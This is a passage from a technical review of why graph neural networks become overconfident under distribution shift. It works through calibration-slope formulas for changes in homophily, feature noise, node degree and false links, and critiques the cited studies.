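The formula is better read as a heuristic than as an exact probability, and in the appendix Fuchsgruber and colleagues replace the equals sign with an approximately-equal sign. For a purely linear classifier, Z is never finite, because a logit that falls in one direction rises in the opposite one. Yet for seven classes, with the whole space as the classifier's one region, the formula gives a probability of 1/128 that Z is finite. Multiplying across regions is also doubtful because it treats them as independent, while neighbouring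 regions share almost all their weights and may differ in just one hidden unit.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues justify the uniform directions for a network whose initial weights come from a normal distribution. They expect training to make the problem worse because it favors a high logit for one class at each node. That reason is incomplete, because the loss depends only on differences between logits, so lowering the logits of the wrong classes would reduce it just as well.

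Training gives a stronger reason to expect the largest logit to rise. For each training node, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the K logits add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the loss therefore doesn't change the average of the last layer's weight rows, and weight decay shrinks that average towards zero. This keeps the average logit almost constant, so when the logits move apart, the largest one has to rise. Energy and confidence then fail on the same rays, and the assumption of random directions makes the energy score look better than it is. Fuchsgruber and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's update separately, so this holds only approximately for their networks.

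An infinite Z does not prove that energy falls far from the data. The GCN of Fuchsgruber and colleagues has 64 hidden units, and CoraML, one of their citation networks, has 2,879 features. A node's features can therefore change in at least 2,815 independent directions without affecting any hidden unit. The energy is constant along those directions, which makes Z infinite whatever the weights are, and no correction that uses only the hidden units can change that. Ranking nodes does not require Z, but the ranking suffers when energy falls where it should rise. Fuchsgruber and colleagues counter this fall with a Gaussian term that grows faster than the logits.

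### What happens as feature noise grows

In an appendix, Fuchsgruber and colleagues track the confidence and energy of several architectures as feature noise increases. They use this experiment to reconcile the theorem with the earlier findings of underconfidence. Those findings concern nodes similar to the training nodes, whereas overconfidence appears when a shift moves the features far from the training data. The same network can show both, because the slope of the logits far from the training data has little bearing on their size near it.

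The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a node's predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). It is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and 2 for a certain and wrong one. On clean CoraML data, the GCN averaged 0.27. When half the nodes had normally distributed noise as features, the average for those nodes rose to 1.46, the same score as a network that was completely certain of every label and wrong about 73% of them. The nodes with intact features averaged 1.19, because the noise reached them through their neighbours. Giving all seven classes the same probability would have scored 0.86, which is better than the average for either group.

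The size of the noise explains part of this. A CoraML paper contains about 50 of the 2,879 words, so Gaussian noise makes its raw feature row about 7.6 times as long. In Amazon Photo, a network of products, the average row has about 259 of 745 features, and the same noise makes it only 1.7 times as long. The reversal was also weaker there. Ranking nodes by predictive entropy gave an AUROC of 0.44 for detecting novel nodes, against 0.32 on CoraML.

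But size can't be the whole explanation. Noise that includes each word with probability one half gives a CoraML paper about 29 times its usual number of words and multiplies the norm of its raw feature row by 5.4. Yet the Brier score of the noisy nodes was only 0.51, the same as for the mildest noise, which keeps the usual number of words. The theorem doesn't explain these differences, since it gives no distance at which saturation must begin. At a finite distance, the direction of the shift matters too, and only the normally distributed noise includes negative values.

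### Distant errors in drug discovery

An earlier study, *Reliable Graph Neural Networks for Drug Discovery Under Distributional Shift* (Han, Lakshminarayanan and Liu, 2021), tested networks that take a whole molecule as a graph and predict whether it is toxic to the heart. In this study, the most dangerous errors are toxic molecules to which the network gives a probability of toxicity below 0.1. Of these, 60% were more than 0.65 away from the training set in Tanimoto distance, which compares structural fingerprints and runs from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones with nothing in common.

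Han and colleagues explain this by the difference between distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary. A new kind of toxic molecule may have none of the toxic structures that the network learned to recognise. It can then lie far on the safe side of the boundary, and the network is confident because its confidence depends only on distance from the boundary. This explanation is close to the ray argument, but it doesn't require the confidence to reach 1. It also applies to networks that aren't piecewise affine, such as theirs, which updates its nodes with gates that squash values into a fixed range.

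The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the molecules tested were equally distant. In Han and colleagues' two test sets from other sources, 84% and 82% of the molecules were far from the training data, so it would not be surprising if most errors there were distant too. The network's ECE rose from 0.037 on familiar molecules to 0.102 and 0.082 on these shifted sets. But among molecules with a predicted probability of toxicity below 0.1, the share that were actually toxic fell from 4.05% to about 1.7% on both sets, perhaps because toxic molecules were rarer there. The network also tended to be more confident about close molecules than distant ones on the shifted sets, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63. So although many overconfident errors were far from the training data, confidence did not generally rise with distance.

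### Which real shifts resemble this case

The theorem matters most for features without an upper limit, such as payment amounts, uncapped counts or sensor readings. If a data feed switches from pounds to pence, every amount becomes a hundred times as large. In the example with ten inputs, that raises the confidence from 0.51 to 0.993, even if only one node is affected. Checking the range of incoming features, or normalising them, would catch many such cases before they reach the network.

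Word indicators, by contrast, don't increase the norm of a newer paper's feature row. A paper from 2020 uses roughly as many words as one from 2015, and each indicator is still 0 or 1. Words outside the fixed vocabulary don't enter the network. Other words are in the vocabulary but never occur within two steps of a labelled paper. In a two-layer GCN, the input weights for these words get no gradient from the loss, so they stay at their random starting values or, if the first layer has weight decay, shrink towards zero. A paper full of such words contributes little to its own logits, which tends to lower its confidence.

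Many other shifts don't change the size of the features. A paper on a new subject can have an ordinary feature row, and so can an account that has lost most of its links or gained neighbours from other classes. If the network is overconfident about these nodes, the cause must be something other than distance in feature space.

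## When neighbourhoods or features change, confidence stays and accuracy falls

A graph network's weights stay fixed after training. They convert the average over a node's neighbours into logits at a scale that suits the amounts of signal and noise in the training graph's averages. If the neighbours come from more mixed classes, or their features become noisier, the scale is wrong even though no single node's features look unusual. In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Bahi calculates the size of this error for a network simple enough to solve by hand, giving a formula for the calibration slope κ.

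### What the average over neighbours contains

Bahi uses a CSBM with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. In feature space, only the direction of the line through the two class means helps to tell them apart. Along this line, a node's feature is r plus noise for class +1 and −r plus noise for class −1, where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Each of a node's d neighbours shares its class with probability h. The network averages the neighbours' features but not the node's own.

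Take a node of class +1. A neighbour contributes r with probability h and −r with probability 1 − h, so its expected contribution is hr − (1 − h)r = (2h − 1)r. The variance of this two-valued quantity is r² − (2h − 1)²r², which simplifies to 4h(1 − h)r². Feature noise adds σ². Averaging over d independent neighbours leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by d:

mean = (2h − 1)r

variance = (4h(1 − h)r² + σ²)/d

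The first part of the variance comes from random differences in how many neighbours share a node's class. With ten neighbours and h = 0.8, a node has eight neighbours of its own class on average, but some nodes have only six. This part is largest at h = 0.5 and disappears when all neighbours share the node's class or none do. With enough neighbours, the average is approximately normally distributed. Nodes of class −1 have the same distribution with the sign of the mean reversed.

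### From the average to the slope

With two classes, a single logit t is enough, namely the logit of class +1 minus that of class −1. The classifier gets t by multiplying the average by a positive number a. For a node of class +1, t therefore has mean m = a(2h − 1)r and variance s² = a²(4h(1 − h)r² + σ²)/d. To avoid a clash with the noise σ, write the sigmoid function as

sig(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

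For positive t the network predicts class +1 with confidence sig(t). The true probability of class +1 follows from Bayes' rule. The logits of the two classes form two normal curves with the same width, centred at m and −m, and the classes are equally common, so

Pr(+1 | t) = exp(−(t − m)²/2s²) / [exp(−(t − m)²/2s²) + exp(−(t + m)²/2s²)]

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the numerator leaves only the difference of the two exponents. Since (t + m)² − (t − m)² = 4mt, the result is

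Pr(+1 | t) = 1/(1 + exp(−2mt/s²)) = sig(κt), with κ = 2m/s²

So at a positive logit t, the network's confidence is sig(t) and its accuracy is sig(κt). Negative logits behave the same way, with the classes swapped. The network is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. If κ is positive, a temperature of 1/κ corrects the error exactly.

m is proportional to a and s² is proportional to a², so κ is proportional to 1/a, and doubling the weights halves it. Bahi assumes the network was calibrated on the source graph (the one it was trained on), meaning that a was chosen so that κ = 1 there. The network keeps this a on the target graph, where the signal and noise may differ from those on the source graph.

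### When homophily changes

Let hₛ and hₜ be the homophily of the source and the target, and let ρ = r²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio of the features. Substituting the calibrated a into κ gives

κ = [(2hₜ − 1)(1 + 4hₛ(1 − hₛ)ρ)] / [(2hₛ − 1)(1 + 4hₜ(1 − hₜ)ρ)]

The number of neighbours cancels out only because it is the same in both graphs. Fewer links in the target graph would change κ even if nothing else differed.

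Suppose homophily drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and ρ = 1. The signal factor 2h − 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the variance factor rises from 1.64 to 1.96. Together they give κ = (0.2 × 1.64)/(0.6 × 1.96), or about 0.28. At a logit of 2, the network's confidence is still 88%, but the probability that its prediction is right is sig(2κ) = sig(0.56), or about 64%.

The table applies the same formulas to other targets. The last two columns average over all nodes and assume ten neighbours per node.

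| Target homophily | κ | Chance of being right at a confidence of 0.88 | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 (source) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | −0.28 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.33 |

Average confidence falls by 8 percentage points, because the two normal curves move closer together and fewer nodes get extreme logits, but accuracy falls by 43 points. At a homophily of 0.5, the neighbours carry no information about the node's class and the network's predictions are no better than chance, yet its average confidence is 0.85. Some nodes have, by chance, seven neighbours from one class and three from the other, and the large scale a, which was right for the source graph, turns these chance imbalances into large logits.

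Below 0.5, κ is negative and a larger logit means a smaller chance of being right. No positive temperature can correct this, as with the temperature law of Tae and colleagues.

When the target is more homophilous than the source, the network is underconfident. At a target homophily of 0.9, it is right 96% of the time when its confidence is 88%, because its confidence is still scaled for the source's less homophilous neighbourhoods. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) argues, also from a CSBM, that restructuring a homophilic test graph according to its homophily can reduce a fixed network's errors. If the restructuring raises homophily, Bahi's formula implies that the network becomes underconfident as it becomes more accurate.

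The formula is right, but two of Bahi's comments on it are mistaken. As homophily approaches 0.5, the signal shrinks and the variance grows, so both changes lower κ. Bahi says instead that the signal shrinks faster than the variance. κ reduces to (2hₜ − 1)/(2hₛ − 1) when feature noise is much larger than the randomness of the neighbours' classes, whereas Bahi says this happens when the features have no noise. In the example, κ is 0.33 for very noisy features and 0.22 for noise-free ones, so noise-free features make this kind of shift slightly worse.

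Replacing hₛ and hₜ with 1 − hₛ and 1 − hₜ leaves κ unchanged, so the formula doesn't favour homophily. For example, a network trained at 0.2 and used at 0.4 has the same slope as one trained at 0.8 and used at 0.6. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) finds the same symmetry in the distance between the two classes' neighbourhoods, which is proportional to |2h − 1|. A graph where most neighbours belong to the other class can therefore be as easy to learn as a homophilous one. The reliability of the confidence scores depends on whether the pattern in use matches the one in training.

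Bahi also derives an upper limit on the ECE. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so confidence and accuracy at logit t differ by at most |κ − 1|·|t|/4, and the ECE is at most |κ − 1|/4 times the average size of the logits. This limit shrinks to zero as κ approaches 1, but it can be several times too high because the sigmoid reaches that slope only at a logit of 0. For a target homophily of 0.7 in the table, the limit is 0.36 and the true ECE is 0.07; for 0.6, they are 0.51 and 0.18. The limit of 0.51 adds no information, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 0.5 with two classes and a positive κ below 1.

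### When features become noisier

Now keep homophily fixed and add independent noise with variance τ² to every feature. The neighbours' average has the same mean as before, so m doesn't change, but s² grows. With γ = τ²/σ²,

κ = (1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ) / (1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ + γ)

This is below 1 for any added noise, so a previously calibrated network always becomes overconfident. The correct temperature is 1 + γ/(1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ), which rises linearly with the noise.

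With h = 0.8, ρ = 1 and ten neighbours, adding noise with three times the original variance gives κ = 0.35. Predictions made with 88% confidence are then right 67% of the time. Accuracy over all nodes falls from 0.93 to 0.81, while average confidence stays near 0.93. With eight times the original variance, accuracy is 0.73 and average confidence rises to 0.94. Noise pushes some logits towards or across zero and others further from it, and with enough noise, the second effect outweighs the first. Confidence can rise here without the distant inputs that the ReLU theorem requires, but the cause is related, since a linear map has no upper limit on how much it amplifies an unusual average.

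Adding feature noise changes κ a great deal when h is near 1, because the term 4h(1 − h)ρ is then close to zero and feature noise is almost the only noise. When the mix of classes among the neighbours already makes the average very uncertain, the same added noise changes κ less.

### Self-loops and more classes

A standard GCN includes the node itself in the average, and the node always belongs to its own class. Bahi accounts for this by assuming every node has d neighbours. The signal factor becomes 1 + d(2h − 1), and the variance factor becomes 4dh(1 − h)ρ + d + 1. For ten neighbours and a drop in homophily from 0.8 to 0.6, κ is (3 × 17.4)/(7 × 20.6) = 0.36, compared with 0.28 under the earlier formula. The signal vanishes at h = (1 − 1/d)/2, which is 0.45 for ten neighbours. As d grows, the node's own contribution becomes negligible and κ approaches the value given by the earlier formula.

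Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, found the same turning point for individual nodes. They solved for the weights of a linear network trained on two classes with noise-free features, where every training node has homophily h and d neighbours. A test node with homophily h + α then gets the outputs

1 + bα for its true class and −bα for the other, with b = d/(1 + d(2h − 1))

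For ten neighbours and h = 0.8, b is 1.43. A node with homophily 0.6 gets 0.71 and 0.29 instead of 1 and 0, and the prediction flips once its homophily is below 0.45. Training on a strongly heterophilous graph makes b negative, so a node's prediction gets worse when more of its neighbours share its class.

For K equally common classes, the signal is proportional to (Kh − 1)/(K − 1), the normalised homophily from the temperature law. With five classes, a drop in homophily from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces this factor from 0.75 to 0.5, so the signal falls by a third. With two classes it falls by two thirds. The loss is smaller with five because the neighbours from other classes are spread over four classes instead of all belonging to one.

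With three or more classes, a single temperature only approximately corrects the whole graph after the shift. Bahi concludes that it does correct the whole graph, because the shift rescales the expected logits of all classes by the same factor, but the shift also changes the noise from the neighbours' class mix. The shape of this noise depends on the node's own class, so the exact probabilities are no longer a softmax of rescaled logits. Tae and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the class mix at its expected value.

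### Tests on simulated and real graphs

Bahi first checked the formula on two-class graphs generated by the CSBM, with a source homophily of 0.8, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and target homophilies between 0.55 and 0.9. The measured slope followed the formula both above and below 1. Without correction, the ECE rose from 0.004 at the source to 0.25, and applying the predicted temperature reduced it to 0.02 or less. Over a grid of source and target homophilies and three signal-to-noise ratios, the predicted temperature correlated at r = 0.99 with the best temperature fitted on target labels. The average error was 0.11, while most temperatures lay between 0.5 and 3.

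The data came from the model that the formula assumes, so this agreement mainly confirms the algebra and shows that about 20 neighbours are enough for the normal approximation. A somewhat harder test used a trained two-layer GCN on CSBM graphs, with a feature shift that lowered its accuracy to 0.61. Its ECE was 0.203 without calibration, 0.191 with a temperature fitted on the source, and 0.024 with a temperature fitted on target labels. So the nonlinear network also became overconfident, and a single temperature fitted on target labels mostly corrected this.

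Bahi added increasing amounts of feature noise to five real graphs with homophily between 0.05 and 0.84. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened steadily with the noise, as the theory predicts, going from +0.07 to +0.29 on the minesweeper graph. On the questions graph it stayed almost flat, which Bahi attributes to the network's high accuracy of 0.97. Class imbalance may be a simpler explanation, since a network that nearly always predicts the common class stays accurate however noisy the features are. The CSBM assumes balanced classes, so it doesn't account for this.

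The preprint says the gap between confidence and accuracy never changed sign, but it reports a change from −0.07 to +0.57 on roman-empire, a graph with 18 classes. The network there went from underconfident to severely overconfident. This contradicts the preprint's description of its data but not the theory. A shift multiplies a network's existing slope, so with two classes, an underconfident network with κ = 1.5 becomes overconfident, with κ = 0.53, if noise multiplies its slope by 0.35. The prediction that noise produces only overconfidence assumes the network was calibrated beforehand, and this one apparently was not.

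In a separate test at one fixed noise level, a temperature fitted on the source worsened calibration on roman-empire, raising the ECE from 0.145 to 0.206, perhaps because it removed the network's initial underconfidence. The source temperature reduced the ECE on the other four graphs.

A single temperature fitted on noisy, labelled target nodes brought the ECE down to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five graphs. This result, which Bahi treats as support for the theory, is weak evidence for it. When most confidences lie close together, a low ECE requires little more than matching average confidence to accuracy, and one adjustable number can do that under many kinds of error. The experiments on real graphs also did not test the formula for κ itself. The classifier was a logistic regression on features averaged over several steps. On roman-empire, which has a homophily of 0.05 and 18 classes,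 the formula's signal factor is practically zero, which implies that the neighbours' average should carry no information.

The correct temperature is unknown in practice because it depends on the target's homophily and noise, or equivalently on the model's accuracy on the target. Bahi's label-free method, STAC, estimates that accuracy with mixed results.

### Biased labels and heterophily

Other studies confirm that accuracy falls but did not measure confidence. In *Shift-Robust GNNs* (2021), Zhu and colleagues built biased training sets by picking random starting nodes and adding nearby nodes with the same label. They measured nearness by personalised PageRank, the chance that a random walk which keeps returning to the starting node is at a given node. A GCN trained on a random sample of Cora labelled 80.8% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 67.6% for one trained on the biased samples.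 Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 62.7% on CiteSeer and from 79.8% to 60.6% on PubMed.

On the much larger ogb-arxiv citation network, the biased sample lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points with 1% of the nodes labelled, but by only 3.8 points with 5%. The edges remained useful, since a network that used only the features reached just 49.7% accuracy on the biased Cora samples.

This sampling method favours nodes close to others of the same class, so the labelled nodes probably have more homophilous neighbourhoods than the rest of the graph. If so, training on them and predicting the rest resembles the drop from 0.8 to 0.6, and a calibration set drawn from the same biased sample would not reveal the resulting overconfidence. Measuring confidence on these splits would show whether this happens.

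Zhu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift*, looked for the reason GNNs are so sensitive. They also use a two-class CSBM, but shift the features of all nodes in the same direction, by a fraction δ of r. Averaging cancels independent noise but not a shift that all the neighbours share. For class +1, the average after the shift has a mean of

(2h − 1)r − δr

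A classifier that uses only a node's own features keeps the typical node of this class on the correct side until the feature shift δ reaches 1. For a GCN without self-loops, the limit is 2h − 1, which is 0.6 when homophily h is 0.8 and 0.2 when h is 0.6. Heterophilous neighbours make the network more vulnerable to a change in the features because they weaken the signal but not the shift. In simulations, a GCN made almost no errors on the source graph while a network without edges got about 20% wrong, but the GCN did worse under large shifts. A GCN trained on synthetic versions of Cora and a product network with a homophily of 1 performed worse as the homophily of the test graphs fell.

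They also claim that a GCN always worsens the shift when only homophily changes, but their formula gives zero in that case as long as homophily stays above 0.5. The formula counts the nodes whose most probable class differs between source and target. Above 0.5, a positive logit still means that class +1 is more probable, so the most probable class stays the same. Only its probability changes, which is what κ measures.

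The distinction also determines what retraining could achieve. *Matcha* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) splits the accuracy lost under a shift into a part that a new classifier on the same averages could recover and a part it couldn't. In the paper's CSBM, shifting all features by the same amount causes only the first kind of loss, since the classes remain as distinct as before and only the boundary is in the wrong place. A fall in homophily or in the number of neighbours causes only the second kind, because the classes now overlap. In that case, a correct temperature makes confidence match accuracy but doesn't recover any accuracy. Changing the weights in the average can help. For a node with d neighbours, the best total weight on the neighbours, relative to 1 for the node's own features, is d(2h − 1), where h is homophily. With ten neighbours, this weight falls from 6 to 2 when homophily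 drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

### Shifts that one slope can't describe

**If every node's features shift by the same amount**, accuracy no longer depends only on the size of the logit. Suppose the shift lowers every logit by 3, which in the ten-neighbour example requires δ of about 0.41. The log-odds of class +1 at logit t are then t + 3 instead of κt. The network is 88% confident at logits of both 2 and −2, but it is right 99% of the time at 2 and only 27% of the time at −2. It is therefore underconfident when it predicts class +1 and overconfident when it predicts class −1. Adding 3 to every logit would correct both errors, but no temperature can. Bahi's independent noise excludes this case, although a changed sensor or a new recording practice could easily produce it.

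**Uneven shifts** make the slope κ differ between nodes. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes work by Mao and colleagues in which GNNs did well on nodes with the most common neighbourhood pattern in their graph and poorly on nodes with less common patterns. If half the nodes keep κ = 1 and noise lowers κ to 0.35 for the other half, a prediction made with 88% confidence has an 88% chance of being right in the first half and a 67% chance in the second.

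Bahi's claim that separate temperatures for each node are useless when a single κ applies to the whole graph holds only if nothing is known about a node beyond its logit. Even in a graph with one overall homophily, some nodes have, by chance, a larger share of same-class neighbours than others. An estimate of a node's own homophily would therefore justify a different temperature for it, as in the law of Tae and colleagues.

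Deep, nonlinear networks have no such formula. With several layers, the noise is averaged more than once, and the ReLUs can switch on or off as the noise grows, so the slope may vary with the size of the logit. Bahi expects the results to hold only qualitatively for these networks. In *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) warn that calibrating a GNN on familiar data does not necessarily improve its calibration under shift.

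**New classes** fall outside the model. Accuracy on their nodes is zero at every logit, but the confidence, sig(κt), is at least one half for any nonnegative κ. Dividing the logits by a larger temperature would lower the confidence only towards one half.

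## How sparse neighbourhoods and false edges inflate confidence

An average over few neighbours is noisier than one over many, but a trained network converts both into logits at the same scale, which suits the number of links a typical training node had. A node with far fewer links can therefore get equally large logits from weaker evidence. False links cause a different problem by adding neighbours whose classes are unrelated to the node's own.

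### Fewer links at the same scale

The slope formula in the previous section assumed the same number of neighbours in the source and the target. In Bahi's appendix, the slope before the scale a is calibrated is

κ = 2d(2h − 1)r / ( a(4h(1 − h)r² + σ²) )

This is proportional to the node's degree d (its number of links). If the source has dₛ neighbours per node and the target has dₜ, the earlier expression for κ has to be multiplied by dₜ/dₛ.

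Bahi does not draw this conclusion, and the numbers below are calculated from the formula, not measured. If homophily stays the same and the number of neighbours falls from 20 to 5, κ is 0.25. At a logit of 2, the network's confidence is 88%, but its chance of being right is sig(0.25 × 2), or about 62%. With a homophily of 0.8 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, accuracy over all nodes falls from 98% to 85%, while average confidence falls only from 98% to 96%.

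The same error can occur without any shift, since most graphs contain both sparse and well-connected nodes. If the scale suits nodes with ten neighbours, κ is 0.5 for nodes with five and 2 for nodes with twenty. Predictions made with 88% confidence are then right 73% of the time for nodes with five neighbours and 98% of the time for nodes with twenty. Separate temperatures for sparse and well-connected nodes would help, and they would need no new labels, because the number of links each node has is already known from the graph.

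The temperature law of Tae and colleagues, in which the ideal temperature is proportional to 1/(1 + d·h̃), implies nearly the same correction. For two classes and a homophily of 0.8, h̃ is 0.6, so going from 20 neighbours to 5 raises the temperature by a factor of 13/4. This corresponds to a κ of 0.31, a little milder than 0.25 because their average includes the node itself, whose class is never in doubt. Tae and colleagues caution that their theory does not cover random fluctuations at low degree.

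### What the weighting changes

A GCN does not take a plain average. Let n be a node's number of neighbours plus one, and suppose each neighbour has the typical count N. Each neighbour then gets the weight 1/√(nN), so, leaving the node's own term aside, the GCN computes

(1/√(nN)) Σⱼ xⱼ = √(n/N) · (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ

This is the plain average multiplied by √(n/N). A sparse node's logits shrink by that factor, which partly makes up for its weaker evidence:

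κ ≈ (n/N) / √(n/N) = √(n/N)

With a quarter of the usual links, κ is about 0.5 instead of 0.25, and predictions made with 88% confidence are right 73% of the time. Including the node's own features, which get the larger weight 1/n, raises κ to 0.58 in the example with 5 and 20 links.

This protection depends on the neighbours keeping their usual number of links. If every node in the graph drops from 20 links to 5, all the weights become 1/6, the GCN takes a plain average again, and κ is 0.32. A crawl that misses most links throughout a network would therefore cause more overconfidence than a single new account with a few links to well-connected accounts. Bahi's formula for the GCN does not distinguish these cases, because it replaces every node's degree with the average. The error of that approximation grows with the variance of the degrees relative to their squared mean, so a few hubs can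 make the error large.

A GIN sums the features of a node's neighbours, which is correct in this model and makes κ independent of degree. Each neighbour contributes the same expected amount of evidence, so the logit should grow with the number of neighbours. That growth is a fault only when the neighbours do not provide independent evidence.

But calibration errors do not clearly favour sums. *GETS* (2024), which introduces a method for setting node temperatures, compares architectures on ten graphs. Without calibration, the GIN had a lower ECE than the GCN on seven of them, including Cora (3.6% against 22.6%). After both were scaled with a single temperature, the GIN's ECE was lower on only three. Its initial advantage probably came from being less underconfident overall, not from handling degree better.

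### When only one or two neighbours remain

Bahi puts the error of the normal approximation behind κ at the order of 1/√d. It was small at about 20 neighbours, but common benchmarks are much sparser than that. From the node and edge counts in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, the average is 4.0 links per paper on Cora, 2.8 on CiteSeer and 4.5 on PubMed. (*GETS* lists 9.7 for Cora, but its edge count appears to include both directions of every link and a self-loop for every node.)

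The approximation happens to be accurate for the five neighbours in the example above. An exact calculation, which adds up the cases of zero to five same-class neighbours, also gives a 62% chance of being right at a logit of 2.

It breaks down with a single neighbour. Let q be the probability, judging by the neighbour's features, that the neighbour belongs to class +1. The node itself then belongs to class +1 with probability

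hq + (1 − h)(1 − q)

Even if the neighbour's class is certain, this probability cannot exceed h. At a homophily of 0.8, a prediction that relies on one neighbour has at most an 80% chance of being right, but the network's confidence can go higher. Suppose r = σ = 1 and the neighbour's feature is exactly 1, the mean of its class. At the scale calibrated for 20 neighbours, the logit is 14.6, so the network's confidence is above 99.999%, while the true probability is 73%.

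The formula gives 68%, which is slightly too low. For a neighbour with a feature of 3, it gives 90%, which is above the 80% ceiling. So for nodes with one or two links, κ correctly indicates severe overconfidence but can't reliably correct it, because no single slope describes a curve that levels off.

### Nodes without any links

The prediction for an isolated node depends on the network's design. A network that averages only the neighbours has nothing to average, so software usually returns zeros, and the logits equal the last layer's constant terms. Without constant terms, each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K, which is suitably cautious.

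On an isolated node, a standard GCN still has the self-loop, whose weight rises to 1. The network then multiplies a single noisy feature row by a scale fitted to averages over 21 nodes. In the running example, the formula for a network with self-loops gives κ = 0.12. Average confidence on isolated nodes would be 0.98, almost the same as on nodes with 20 links, but accuracy would be 0.84 instead of 0.99. A GAT with self-loops has the same problem, because its attention weights add up to 1 and an isolated node can attend only to itself. New accounts and newly published papers often start out isolated.

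The closest experiment is in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, which removes random edges from the three citation graphs until none are left. The GAT kept a lower ECE than the GCN on Cora and CiteSeer, while the GCN was partly better on PubMed. The study suggests that attention helps calibration when a graph has enough edges. But with no edges left, neither network has neighbours to weight, so attention can't explain any difference that remains. The experiment also doesn't show how a network trained on a complete graph behaves when edges go missing later.

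Hsu and colleagues found smaller calibration errors near labelled nodes and among agreeing neighbours. An isolated node has neither, so this is indirect evidence that isolation worsens calibration. But these are associations within intact graphs, and deleting a link may not have the same effect as never having had one.

### Measurements by degree

The calculation predicts overconfidence on nodes with few links and underconfidence on hubs, but the most direct measurement available contradicts the prediction for hubs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, trained a GCN on PubMed and plotted accuracy against confidence for all nodes and for the quarter with the most links. The network was underconfident overall, but its high-confidence predictions on the well-connected quarter were overconfident.

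Standard calibration methods then made the hubs more overconfident, because they raised confidence throughout the graph, as most nodes required. On Cora, the calibration method that Wang and colleagues tested increased the error of the one class they had singled out. They blame the cross-entropy loss that calibration methods minimise, which rewards a higher logit for the correct class. That may partly explain why calibration failed to help, but not why the hubs were overconfident to begin with.

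One possible reason is that a hub's neighbours are not independent. In a two-layer GCN, each neighbour's representation already contains some of the hub's own features, and papers that cite the same well-known article often share a narrow topic. Suppose the noise in any two neighbours' contributions has a correlation of 0.1. Averaging d of them then reduces the variance only as much as averaging

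d / (1 + 0.1(d − 1))

independent neighbours would. That is 3.6 for five neighbours, 6.9 for twenty and 9.2 for a hundred. With GCN weights, κ is proportional to this effective number divided by √d. If κ is 1 for a node with 20 neighbours, it is 1.04 with five and 0.59 with a hundred. A weak correlation is thus enough to reverse the prediction, leaving sparse nodes nearly calibrated and hubs overconfident.

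Tae and colleagues argue that neighbours' logits are nearly independent, given the centre node's features, as long as K²d²/n is small, where n is the number of nodes. It is about 0.01 on PubMed but about 1,700 on Reddit, where posts average about 490 links. They assume links are placed randomly, so they may understate the correlation even on PubMed.

Hubs could also be less likely to share a label with their neighbours, for example because papers on many subjects cite a popular method. Wang and colleagues did not separate these explanations, and comparing hubs with the whole graph provides little evidence about the nodes with the fewest neighbours.

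Tae and colleagues also computed a version of ECE that groups nodes by degree. For a GCN on PubMed with a single fitted temperature, ordinary ECE was 1.2% and degree-grouped ECE was 2.6%, so a temperature that suits the graph as a whole can leave calibration errors that vary with degree. The degree-grouped measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it can't show which nodes were overconfident.

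It can, however, test whether degree matters more when the weights add up to one, as they do in a GAT. The results are mixed. With a single temperature, the degree-grouped error was larger for the GAT than for the GCN on Reddit (3.2% against 1.9%) and ogbn-arxiv (3.3% against 1.7%), but smaller on PubMed (0.8% against 2.6%) and CoraFull (1.8% against 4.8%).

Degree may still be informative despite the near-zero correlation between PageRank and correctness in the same study, because that analysis had already controlled for degree. *GETS* offers weak evidence that it is. It trains seven small calibration networks on different combinations of logits, features and degree, and another component chooses two of them for each node. The first choice was often the network that used logits and features, and the second was often one that used degree.

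### False links

False links lower homophily. If a random link replaces each of a node's links with probability f, and the K classes are equally common, the new homophily is

h′ = (1 − f)h + f/K

For two classes, 2h′ − 1 equals (1 − f)(2h − 1), so the signal in the average falls in proportion to the share of links replaced. With h = 0.9 and half the links replaced, homophily drops to 0.7. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,

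κ = (0.4 × 1.36) / (0.8 × 1.84) ≈ 0.37

and predictions made with 88% confidence are right 68% of the time.

Missing and false links affect confidence differently. The table compares their effects for nodes that start with ten links and a homophily of 0.9, using the plain average over neighbours and the normal approximation.

| Change to the ten links | κ | Chance of being right at a confidence of 0.88 | Average confidence | Accuracy |
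|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ten random links added | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Five links lost | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Five links replaced at random | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Adding ten false links lowers accuracy more than losing five true ones, but it harms calibration less. The false links pull the average towards zero, which reduces confidence, and the extra neighbours reduce noise. Losing links doesn't change the expected average, so confidence hardly changes. Replacing true links with false ones is the worst case because it weakens the signal without adding neighbours.

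### Rewiring real graphs

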